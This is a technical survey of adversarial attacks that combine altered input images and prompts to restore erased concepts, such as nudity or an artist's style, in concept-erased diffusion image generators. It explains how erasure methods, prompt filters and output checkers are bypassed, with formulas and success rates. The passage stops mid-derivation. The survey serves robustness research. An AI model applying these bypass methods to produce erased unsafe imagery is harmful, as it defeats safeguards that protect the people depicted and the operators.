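# Adversarial Image and Text Inputs Combined Against Concept-Erased Image Generators

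## What is an erased image generator, and where does a picture enter it?

Text-to-image generators turn a written description into a picture. Much of the research on them uses Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's makers trained it on more than 2.3 billion captioned web images and chose not to leave out the unsavoury ones. So it can draw a church or a parachute, but it can also imitate a named painter or produce sexual and violent images.

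Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The result is called an erased model. The concept may be a style such as Van Gogh's, an object such as a parachute, or a kind of unsafe content. The alternative is to filter the training data and retrain, but this takes a lot of compute and can fail to remove the concept completely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered images. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

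Many generators let a user supply an input image along with the text prompt to guide the result, and the two together make a paired input. Designers of erasure methods have mostly focused on the prompt, and an attacker who alters the image can sometimes bring the erased concept back. How this works depends on where the prompt and the image each enter the generator.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). During training, a diffusion model receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise it predicts until a picture remains.

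Running this on raw pixels takes a great deal of computation, most of it on detail that people barely notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore added an image encoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and an image decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. With eightfold compression along each side, one of the settings they tested, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. All the noising and denoising happens in the latent, and the decoder runs once, at the end.

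The denoiser is a neural network of a type called a U-Net. Alongside it sits a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the denoiser ε_θ to make this error small, on average over pictures, captions c, noise ε and noise levels t:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here z_t is the latent after noising to level t. The denoiser takes the caption as an input, so the noise it predicts depends on the text.

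Text reaches the denoiser through layers called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the half-finished picture, one for each location in the latent. The keys K and values V come from the text, by multiplying each word's vector by the matrices W_K and W_V. The more closely a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the location receives. The length of the vectors, d, is used only to keep the numbers in range. With the prompt "a parachute over a church", some region of the latent will match "parachute" strongly, and the denoiser will tend to form a canopy there.

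Other layers contribute to the picture without using the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word. Self-attention, in which parts of the picture exchange information, supplied features of a car in both cases. They call the cross-attention weights a "gateway to the prompt", which is apt, though much of the model lies outside those weights.

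One more piece of arithmetic matters for what follows. At each step Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t)]

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term acts as a direction towards images that match the prompt more closely, and s, usually well above 1, sets how far to move that way. Several defences work by reversing the direction.

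### Where the input image comes in

Ordinary generation starts from pure noise. Image-to-image generation starts partway, from a picture under a layer of noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the procedure as a way of turning rough coloured strokes into realistic images, and it needs no retraining. In a latent diffusion model the encoder first converts the input image to a latent z. The program then mixes in noise:

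z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

A fixed schedule sets ᾱ_t, a number between 0 and 1, for each noise level. It is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when the mixture is almost all noise. If ᾱ_t = 0.25, the picture has weight √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise has weight √0.75, about 0.87. The squares of the two weights always add up to 1, so if the latent has the same variance as the noise, the picture accounts for a quarter of the mixture's variance and the noise for three quarters. The denoiser then runs as usual from that noise level, with the prompt steering every remaining step through cross-attention.

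A latent at half weight under that much noise looks like static, but much of the picture survives. Broad features, such as a bright canopy against a dark sky, extend over many cells of the grid, and noise tends to cancel out across them. Fine texture is lost first. The user sets the amount of noise by choosing the starting point. Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the guide. At the extreme, the guide has no influence.

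Where the picture enters matters because it replaces the early denoising steps, which settle much of the final image. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) found that the first ten or so of 50 denoising steps were enough to identify the weights responsible for most concepts, and took this as a sign that styles and objects form early. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar order in portraits, where a vague outline of some face appears before the identity of a particular person. The input image also arrives as a latent, through the image encoder, and never passes through the text encoder or the matrices W_K and W_V.

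### What erasure changes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, set two formal conditions for an erased model. For prompts about an erased concept, it must share no outputs with the original model. For all other prompts, the similarity between its outputs and the original's must exceed a chosen threshold. Taken literally, the first condition is too weak, because a model meant to forget parachutes could still draw them as long as its images differed from the original's. In practice, a detector decides whether the concept is present. Both conditions cover only text prompts, not input images.

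The methods differ mainly in which part of the model they alter. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota and colleagues, uses fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model for a narrow purpose. A frozen copy of the original supplies the target:

ε_new(z_t, c) ← ε_old(z_t) − η · [ε_old(z_t, c) − ε_old(z_t)]

The bracketed term is the direction used in classifier-free guidance, but here it is subtracted. If c is "Van Gogh", the name pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style, and η sets how strongly. The method needs no training images because the original model's predictions define what to avoid.

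ESD has two versions, and their differences matter for paired inputs. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely changes other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts whether or not the prompt names the erased concept, but when its designers used it on Van Gogh, it also removed features from other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for content that must not appear however the prompt is worded.

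Closed-form editing skips training altogether. UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, computes new versions of W_K and W_V directly. Each new matrix W minimizes

Σ ‖W·c − W_old·d‖² + Σ ‖W·k − W_old·k‖²

where c stands for the text vectors to erase, d for harmless replacements and k for vectors to preserve. In effect "Van Gogh" now produces the keys and values that "art" used to produce. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes under a minute. It scales up to a point. On everyday captions the match between text and image (the CLIP score, explained below) was 31.32 for the original model, 30.08 after UCE had erased 100 artists, and 21.06 after 500.

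*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computed text vector can bypass an edit of this kind. The vector, c′, has nearly the same effect in the edited model as the original word had before the edit, so that W_new·c′ ≈ W_old·c. This problem also has an exact solution, and feeding c′ to a UCE model brought the erased content back. The paper's method, RECE, erases c′ as well, then solves for the next such vector, and repeats. A penalty keeps c′ small so that the repeated edits do not damage unrelated concepts. The procedure takes about three seconds.

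MACE addresses a different leak, in which the vectors of neighbouring tokens absorb some of a word's meaning. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-text token, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore edits the keys and values of the surrounding words in closed form and trains a small add-on module for each concept to suppress the word itself. It then fuses the modules, and can erase up to 100 concepts at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists MACE under closed-form editing, while *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls it a hybrid, which seems more accurate.

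Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns to erase a concept. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between finding a prompt that revives the concept and updating the model to resist it. A first version, built on ESD, cut the success rate of one text attack on nudity from 73 to 43 per cent but visibly damaged ordinary pictures. The revised method adds a set of unrelated prompts whose outputs must not change, and trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which worked better. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights alone and inserts small "eraser" modules after the cross-attention layers, amounting to 0.37 per cent of the denoiser's parameters. It alternates between training these modules and optimizing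 text vectors to defeat them.

ConceptPrune erases a concept by setting weights to zero. Chavhan and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as an object "in Van Gogh style" and the same object with no style, and recorded which weights in the feed-forward layers mattered more for the styled version. Zeroing these weights, about 0.12 per cent of the total, removed the style. The feed-forward layers process the picture's features after cross-attention has mixed in the text, so the edit doesn't depend on how the text enters.

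SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), by Schramowski and colleagues, changes the guidance formula during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. It subtracts a term that points towards an unwanted concept, which the operator describes in words. The subtraction starts only after a warm-up period, to preserve the overall composition. Strictly speaking, this isn't concept erasure, since the model can still do everything it could before, but evaluations usually test SLD alongside erasure methods.

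Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024 and are still used for comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD, UCE and RECE. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching generators, which are a newer design that predicts a velocity instead of noise.

### Filters and checkers

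Erasure works inside the generator, while two other common defences work outside it. A prompt filter examines the text before generation and blocks some requests. An output checker is a classifier that examines the finished image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion came with an output checker that replaces any image it detects as unsafe with a black one.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *REFORGE* that prompt filters can block innocent requests, and that output checkers add delay and waste the computation used for discarded pictures. A bigger weakness is that anyone who runs an open model can delete the checker. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website generating images that the bundled checker would have withheld. Erasure appeals to developers who publish weights because there is no separate component to switch off. The argument for erasure is weaker on a hosted service,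 where users can't remove the filter or the checker, and where the operator can put both around an erased model.

### Measuring an attack

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. Anyone can get this access if the weights are downloadable. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the target and look at the outputs, but they can also use gradients from a different, public model to build an attack that may also work on the target.

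The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output. For parachutes, Zou and colleagues used a standard image classifier as the detector and counted a success only if "parachute" was its top answer, so a small parachute above a large church might well count as a failure. For Van Gogh, they used a classifier of painting styles.

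An attack's success rate means little without the success rate of the unaltered prompts. In the same experiments, unaltered parachute prompts produced a parachute from the parachute-erased UCE model 6.66 per cent of the time (3 of 45 prompts). Unaltered Van Gogh prompts produced the style from the Van Gogh-erased UCE model for all 48 prompts. A 100 per cent success rate on the Van Gogh model would not show that an attack could defeat erasure, because the style had not been erased according to this detector.

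The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in a common space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. Researchers use it to check that an erased model still follows ordinary prompts, and that an attack returns the picture the prompt described and not just any picture containing the concept. The score can't replace a detector, because a model that produces the concept less often can score higher. With plain parachute prompts, Zou and colleagues recorded a CLIP score of 26.66 for AdvUnlearn and 24.12 for the ESD model, although parachutes appeared in only 4.44 per cent of AdvUnlearn's outputs and 15.55 per cent of ESD's.

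### Attacks through text alone

The earliest attacks on erased models changed only the prompt. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) is a white-box attack that uses an original, unerased model as a guide. It searches for a prompt c′ that makes the erased model's noise predictions resemble those of the original model under the forbidden prompt c:

minimize over c′: ‖ε_original(z_t, c) − ε_erased(z_t, c′)‖²

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, dispensed with the second model. Their white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, takes a reference image, meaning a picture that shows the erased concept, adds noise ε to it, and searches for the prompt under which the erased model predicts that noise best:

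minimize over c′: ‖ε − ε_erased(x_t, c′)‖²

where x_t is the noised reference image. The reasoning goes through Bayes' rule. If a prompt helps the model denoise a picture of a parachute, then the model assigns that picture a high probability given the prompt, and so the prompt is a good candidate for producing parachutes. A picture is already involved here, but only as a target during the search. The generator itself still receives nothing except text.

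Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the target model. Gong and colleagues describe it as first extracting a general representation of a concept and then searching for prompts that express it, without prior knowledge of the model.

Searches of this kind showed that a clean result on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of robustness. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three art styles with several methods and attacked each one. They also tried textual inversion, which optimizes a text vector and so isn't limited to actual words. The figures give the percentage of outputs in which a classifier detected the erased concept.

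| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 |

RECE held up fairly well against altered words but badly against free vectors, which is odd because its own procedure finds and erases such vectors. Presumably there are many more of them than the procedure can find in a few rounds.

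Text-only attacks have two drawbacks for the attacker. Altering the prompt tends to weaken the match between prompt and image. Across the six erased models that Zou and colleagues tested on parachutes, Ring-A-Bell's prompts gave an average CLIP score of 21.54, against 25.27 for the plain prompts. Defenders can also train models to resist altered text. Ring-A-Bell recovered the parachute in 12 of 45 cases from the ESD model, but in only 1 of 45 from AdvUnlearn, which has a hardened text encoder. Liu and colleagues responded with RECALL, an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and optimizes the input image.

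## What counts as optimizing an image and a prompt jointly?

Liu and colleagues write that RECALL "jointly optimizes" its adversarial image, even though the prompt stays fixed. Other papers use "joint" and "multi-modal" just as loosely, for procedures that search over different things. To compare these attacks, we can write down the problem that an attacker who controls both inputs would try to solve, then check which parts of it each published attack addresses.

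### The full problem

minimize over δ and p: L(G_u(x + δ, p), c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and p ∈ P

Here G_u is the erased model, x is a starting picture, δ is the change to that picture, p is the prompt and c is the erased concept. The loss L falls as the output shows more of the concept. If c is "parachute", L could be one minus the probability that an image classifier assigns to "parachute".

The bound ε limits how far the picture may change, and P is the set of allowed prompts, for example those that pass a prompt filter. Without the bound, an attacker could replace x with a photograph of a parachute, and the generator might only have to copy it. RECALL's formal problem has no such bound, so we can't infer from its results what a barely visible change could do.

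The same pair of inputs also gives different pictures with different noise, so strictly L should be an average over the noise. Many papers count an attack as successful if any of several generated images shows the concept, which gives a higher success rate than a single try.

Even general statements of the problem tend to leave one of the inputs out of the optimization. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* puts an adversarial latent and an adversarial prompt in the same formula but minimizes only over the latent. This is odd, since most of the attacks it later describes search over text.

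### Five ways to arrive at a pair

An attacker can produce a paired input in at least five ways:

- Simultaneous search: every step adjusts the image and the prompt together.
- Alternating search: the attacker improves the image while holding the prompt still, then improves the prompt while holding the image still, and repeats.
- Separate halves: the attacker optimizes an image and a prompt independently and combines them at the end.
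- One half: the attacker optimizes one input and keeps the other fixed throughout.
- Unoptimized pair: the attacker submits an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a church, with an ordinary prompt.

Only simultaneous and alternating search count as joint optimization, because only they adjust each input based on the other. The unoptimized pair hardly counts as an attack, but experiments need it as a control. If an ordinary photograph of a parachute and the word "parachute" already make the erased model generate parachutes, their return can't be attributed to the optimization.

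Some attacks make a single pass, optimizing the image and then the prompt. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on vision-language models (which take images and text and reply in text), includes one called BAP. BAP finishes the image first and then revises the prompt in up to five attempts, though the paper describes BAP's core idea as joint optimization of the visual and textual parts. The revisions can take the image into account, but BAP never updates the image to suit the revised prompt, so it performs at most half a round of alternating search.

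### Why pixels and words need different searches

Making a pixel very slightly brighter changes the loss very slightly. The image encoder, denoiser and decoder are all differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel at once. The attacker takes a small step against the gradient to lower the loss, and scales the total change back if it exceeds ε.

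A prompt can't be changed gradually, because it consists of tokens from a fixed list, and a user can't type anything halfway between "church" and "parachute". The text encoder turns each token into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step away from the vector for "church" almost always lands on a point that belongs to no token. The gradient can suggest promising substitutions, but it's only reliable for small changes, and the other tokens are usually far away. The attacker therefore has to try real substitutions and measure the loss for each. There are too many prompts to try them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

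An attack can also search over the prompt's vectors instead of its tokens. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on attacks against text-to-image systems, calls this soft optimization and calls a search over tokens hard optimization. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses soft optimization, adding a learned change to the prompt's vector and limiting the length of that change, much as ε limits the change to an image.

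Soft optimization makes simultaneous search straightforward because the image and prompt changes are both lists of numbers, so one gradient covers both. However, the attacker must be able to insert vectors into the model, which is possible when running downloaded weights but not when typing into a website. Alternating search, with gradient steps for the image and trial substitutions for the text, better suits an attack that has to end in a typeable prompt.

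### When a joint search does better

Write L(δ, p) for the loss that a given pair produces, and let p₀ be the original prompt. An image-only attack considers only pairs of the form (δ, p₀). If p₀ is an allowed prompt, the joint search can choose any of those pairs as well, so its best result is at least as good:

min over δ, p of L(δ, p) ≤ min over δ of L(δ, p₀)

The same argument applies to text-only attacks, which are restricted to pairs with δ = 0. The joint optimum is therefore at least as good as the better of the two single-input optima.

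This guarantee holds only if p₀ is allowed. If a filter blocks the word "parachute", an image-only attack that uses the word is not among the pairs the joint problem allows, and it might beat all of them. The inequality also compares only the best possible results. An actual joint search has far more to explore, so with the same amount of computing it could easily do worse than a simpler attack.

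The joint optimum is strictly better only if some allowed pair of image and prompt has a lower loss than both the best image-only attack and the best text-only attack. Such a pair exists if, at the optimum of the better single-input attack, an allowed change to the other input lowers the loss further.

A toy example shows how much an attacker can gain by combining an image and a prompt. Suppose the image adds *a* to a score, the prompt adds *b*, and the erased model produces the concept once the score reaches 1.2. Each input has its own check, which it passes only if it adds at most 0.5. One input alone can reach only 0.5. If the contributions just add up, the pair can reach 1.0, which is still too low. If they also interact, so that the score is *a* + *b* + 2*ab*, the maximum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the attack succeeds without triggering either check.

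This doesn't yet show a need for joint search. In the example, an attacker could push each input to 0.5 separately, combine them and reach the same 1.5. Searching jointly pays off when the best choice for one input depends on the choice for the other. Suppose the attacker has two altered images and two altered prompts, with these invented scores:

| | Plain prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
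| Plain image | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Image A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Image B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

An attacker who optimizes the image and prompt separately picks image A and prompt A, since each is the best on its own, and the pair scores 1.0. Alternating search from the plain inputs reaches the same pair, selecting image A and then prompt A. It stops there because switching either one alone lowers the score to 0.9. Only a search over pairs, or an alternating search that happens to start from image B or prompt B, finds the pair of image B and prompt B, which scores 1.3 and passes the threshold.

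The image and text plausibly interact in a real generator, because cross-attention multiplies queries from the image by keys from the text, so a word's effect depends on what is already in the image. Only experiments can show how strong the interaction is, and attack success rates are a poor measure of it. If the threshold for the earlier, purely additive score drops to 0.8, each input alone scores 0.5 and always fails, while the two together score 1.0 and always succeed. Success rises from 0 to 100 per cent without any interaction. A better test would record the loss under four conditions (neither input altered, only the image, only the text, and both) and check whether the improvement from altering both exceeds the sum of the two separate improvements.

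### MMA-Diffusion and other separately made halves

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents the attack most often called "multimodal". It combines a prompt aimed at a prompt filter with an image aimed at an output checker. The paper describes using both attacks "simultaneously", meaning that the prompt and image are submitted together, but the attackers made each one separately for its own purpose.

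Yang and colleagues tested the images on an image-editing task in which every case used one of 60 altered pictures. They used three output checkers: the one bundled with Stable Diffusion and two other unsafe-image classifiers, MHSC and Q16. An image counted as a success if it got past the checker and six human evaluators judged that it contained the unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of cases with at least one success in four generated images, then the percentage for a single image.

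| Output checker | Natural prompt, four images | Altered prompt, four images | Natural prompt, one image | Altered prompt, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | 88.52 | 85.48 | 78.69 | 75.52 |
| MHSC | 30.91 | 29.09 | 23.64 | 22.45 |
| Q16 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 15.45 | 13.36 |

Altering both inputs did slightly worse than altering one. This is consistent with the inequality above because the natural prompts had no filter to pass, and they used words that a filter would have blocked, so they weren't allowed in the harder setting. With altered prompts, the attack got past a filter, and its success rate was about three percentage points lower, or roughly two pictures out of 60, which could be chance. The choice of checker mattered much more. The attack had access to Stable Diffusion's own checker but not to the other two, and against those it succeeded only 20 to 31 per cent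 of the time.

Optimizing the image and the prompt separately was reasonable here because each faces its own obstacle, so there is little to coordinate. But in a concept-erased generator, both act on the same altered denoising process, so separate optimization could miss the best pair, as in the table of invented scores.

*Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in the same way. Its U3-Attack pairs a prompt to get past the filter with an image to get past the checker, again optimized separately. The paper also retested MMA-Diffusion's images on 61 cases and got somewhat lower figures than the original paper: 83.6 per cent against Stable Diffusion's checker, 23.0 against MHSC and 16.4 against Q16. On Runway's commercial editing service, which had both a filter and a checker, U3-Attack's pairs succeeded in 33 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on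 which detector judged the results. These rates were 21 to 30 percentage points higher than MMA-Diffusion's.

Neither paper tested its image and prompt together on an erased model. Yan and colleagues gave erased models only the prompts. They counted an attack as successful if either of two images showed unsafe content. U3-Attack's prompts succeeded on average 95.0 per cent of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30.8 per cent on an ESD model. MMA-Diffusion's prompts had similar averages of 92.4 and 30.1 per cent. Erasure therefore stopped about two thirds of these text attacks, so adding an image could raise the success rate considerably.

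*Concept Corrector* (2025) used MMA-Diffusion's image attack alone to compare erasure methods on an editing task. This tests how well the methods resist altered images, but not whether altering the text too would make the attack more effective.

### Attacks that hold one input fixed

Most attacks on erased models change only one input. UnlearnDiffAtk, from Zhang and colleagues, searches over the prompt, while RECALL and REFORGE search over the image. In REFORGE, Zou and colleagues move the image's latent towards that of a reference image. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) also attacks through the image and tests this with 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for beautiful flowers.

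A related group of attacks controls the latent from which generation starts, without supplying an image in the usual way. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces one called IVO. It takes a reference image, approximately reverses the original model's generation process to get a starting latent, and then adjusts that latent while the prompt stays fixed. Its objective combines restoring the concept with keeping the result consistent with the prompt. IVO brought concepts back in models erased by ESD, ConceptPrune and STEREO. *TINA* (2026) bypasses the text altogether, on the premise that a model's visual knowledge can survive without any link from text to images.

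One of RECALL's experiments comes closer to optimizing both inputs. Liu and colleagues took prompts that MMA-Diffusion had already optimized, kept them fixed, and optimized an image to go with them. They tested the attack on ten models with nudity erased. The prompts alone succeeded 21.25 per cent of the time on average. Adding an unoptimized reference image raised this to 41.80 per cent, and RECALL's optimized image raised it to 88.20 per cent.

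An altered prompt and an altered image can work well together, at least when the attacker fits the image to the prompt. It's less clear whether altering the prompt helped. RECALL averaged 80.77 per cent on the same kind of model with prompts written by ordinary users, only about seven points lower than with the altered prompts. The two sets of prompts also ask for different pictures, so even that gap may have nothing to do with optimizing the text. A cleaner test would run RECALL on the original and altered wording of the same requests.

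### Has anyone searched over both?

Six topic searches of the preprint literature found no attack on a concept-erased model that optimizes an image and a prompt simultaneously or in alternation. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such an attack may exist. Recent overviews are consistent with this result. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, separately tests text prompts, learned text vectors and latents recovered from images. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reviews attacks that optimize prompts and others that probe a model by having it complete part of a picture, but mentions none that searches over both inputs.

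This affects how to read the results for RECALL and similar attacks. If a joint attack can keep the original prompt, the best one would do at least as well as the best image-only attack under the same limits. A defence that withstands an optimized image with fixed text could still fail when the attacker can also adapt the text, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

Research on other kinds of model does address the joint problem. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) studies vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into actions, and defines an objective that minimizes a single loss over changes to both the image and the text. For image generators, the main obstacle is probably computing time. Liu and colleagues report that RECALL, which keeps the text fixed, takes about 65 seconds per attack, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over prompts, takes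 roughly 140 seconds or more. An alternating attack would have to repeat both kinds of search, since each new prompt changes which image works best.

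## Why does splitting an attack between text and picture weaken text-only defences?

A text-only defence limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the prompt. An attacker who can also supply a picture can use it to convey some or all of the erased concept, so the prompt needs to convey less. It's easy to prove that prompt filters can't respond to what the picture conveys. The argument is less rigorous for concept erasure and adversarial training, because retraining a model on some inputs also changes how it handles others.

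### Prompt filters

A prompt filter checks only the prompt, so it gives the same result for a given prompt whatever image comes with it. If it passes "a church at sunset" with no image, it also passes that prompt with an image that makes the generator draw a parachute. It could stop this attack only by blocking the prompt, which would also block users who want a picture of a church.

An attacker who can change only the text needs words that get past the filter and still lead the generator to the parachute. The better the filter predicts what the generator will draw, the fewer prompts do both. An ideal filter would block every prompt that produces a parachute from pure noise, and so stop every text-only attack. A paired input might still get past it, because the input image replaces the pure noise that the filter's prediction is based on.

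Splitting an attack between text and picture helps it evade text-only defences only if the prompt is harmless. In RECALL, Liu and colleagues keep the original prompt, which names the erased concept, so a simple word filter would block the attack.

### PReMA: a harmless prompt and an altered picture

*Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (October 2025) introduces PReMA (Prompt-Restricted Multi-modal Attack), which keeps a harmless prompt fixed and alters only the picture. This could happen in an editing app where the operator writes the prompt and the user only uploads an image.

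Most of the experiments used inpainting, in which a generator redraws a marked region of a picture. The attack searches for the input image x that minimizes

‖[G(x, m, p) − x_target] ⊙ m‖²

Here G(x, m, p) is the generator's output, and x_target is a picture of what the attacker wants. The mask m is 1 inside the region to redraw and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only differences inside the region count. Suppose the source is a photograph of a church, the prompt asks for flowers, and the target has a parachute in the sky. The attack would keep adjusting the photograph until the redrawn patch of sky resembled the target. This requires white-box access, and the objective does not limit how much the photograph may change.

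The researchers used 50 source pictures, 20 harmless prompts, and targets with sexual or disturbing content. They checked the outputs with two classifiers, Stable Diffusion's own output checker and Q16. For sexual targets on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model, the classifiers detected unsafe content in 80 and 48 per cent of outputs, an average of 64 per cent. The average was also 64 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 44 and 37 per cent on two versions of another generator, Kandinsky.

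The 64 per cent figure averages the detection rates of two classifiers that often disagreed, so it isn't the share of outputs with sexual content. From the two rates alone, the share both classifiers flagged could be anything from 28 to 48 per cent. The main results also don't include a detection rate for the same prompts with unaltered pictures, so we can't tell how many detections are due to the attack.

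A second experiment gives better evidence that the attack's success came from the picture. The researchers optimized pictures for one prompt and then paired them with four others. For sexual targets, the average detection rate was 62 per cent with the original prompt and 57 to 62 per cent with the new ones. If the attack had relied on a particular combination of words and image, changing the words should have lowered the rate more. The results were similar for style transfer, where the generator redraws the whole picture, with rates of 68.5 per cent for the original prompt and 61 to 69 per cent for the others.

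All the targets were ordinary models with no concepts erased. The results therefore suggest that a harmless prompt is weak protection when the generator can still draw the unwanted content, but they don't show that a picture can restore an erased concept.

### Can a picture force any output?

The PReMA paper also argues theoretically that an attacker can get any desired output from any prompt by choosing the right picture. It treats the denoiser as a single cross-attention layer, softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where the image latent z enters only through the queries, Q = W_Q · z. It holds the prompt fixed, and with it K and V, then solves for the latent that would produce a chosen output. To do this, it divides the output by V, takes a logarithm to undo the softmax, and then divides by K and W_Q.

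Often there is no such latent. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output at each location is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. Take a prompt of two tokens whose values are the single numbers 2 and 5. An output of 3 is possible, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. An output of 7 would need weights of −2/3 and 5/3, which softmax cannot produce because one is negative. The picture affects only the weights, so no picture can make this prompt produce 7.

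The other steps can fail too. V and K have ordinary inverses only if they are square, which requires as many tokens as there are numbers in each vector. If the prompt has many more tokens than that, no query can produce most sets of weights. Even if a suitable latent exists, an attacker who can only upload pictures also needs a picture that the image encoder maps to it.

The paper then states that the principle holds across many layers, repeated denoising steps and other ways of feeding in the prompt, but doesn't derive this. According to its submission checklist, the paper contains no theoretical results, which seems right.

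A weaker version of the conclusion may still be true, for a different reason. In Stable Diffusion's denoiser, each cross-attention layer adds its result to the features it received, so information from the picture can get past the layer without going through the text. Self-attention also processes that information without using the prompt. An attacker needs only one picture with a recognizable parachute, rather than the ability to reach every possible output.

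The weighted average can even help the defender, because cross-attention can return only mixtures of the prompt's values, whatever picture the attacker supplies. If an erasure method removes the direction that represents parachutes from all of those values, no picture can recover it through that layer, and the attacker has to introduce the parachute by a route that bypasses the text. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes an edit of this kind, erasure by projection in the space of values.

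### What the ESD objective covers

ESD trains the denoiser to match a target that points away from the erased concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper on erasure in newer generators, writes out the full loss, which in the notation used here is

L_ESD(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − (ε_old(z_t, t) − η · [ε_old(z_t, c, t) − ε_old(z_t, t)])‖²

where θ stands for the weights in training, ε_old for the frozen original model and c for the text of the erased concept. The symbol E denotes an average over the noise levels t and the noisy latents z_t that come up during training.

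Gandikota and colleagues produce those latents by starting from pure noise and running the model being trained partway through denoising, with c as the prompt. The loss therefore covers the model's response to one text, on latents that the model itself reaches from noise. As training succeeds, the model stops drawing parachutes when the prompt says "parachute", so latents that clearly contain a parachute should become rarer. In a paired attack, the attacker's picture can start the denoiser from one of these latents.

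A low average loss allows large errors on rare latents. If the average is 0.01, latents that make up 0.1 per cent of the training samples could have an average loss of 10, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The average loss places no limit on errors for latents that never appear in training.

How unusual the starting latent is also depends on how much noise the user adds. Take two pictures with latents z₁ and z₂, and mix each with noise at level t. A standard measure of how different the two noisy mixtures are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

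D = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖z₁ − z₂‖² / 2

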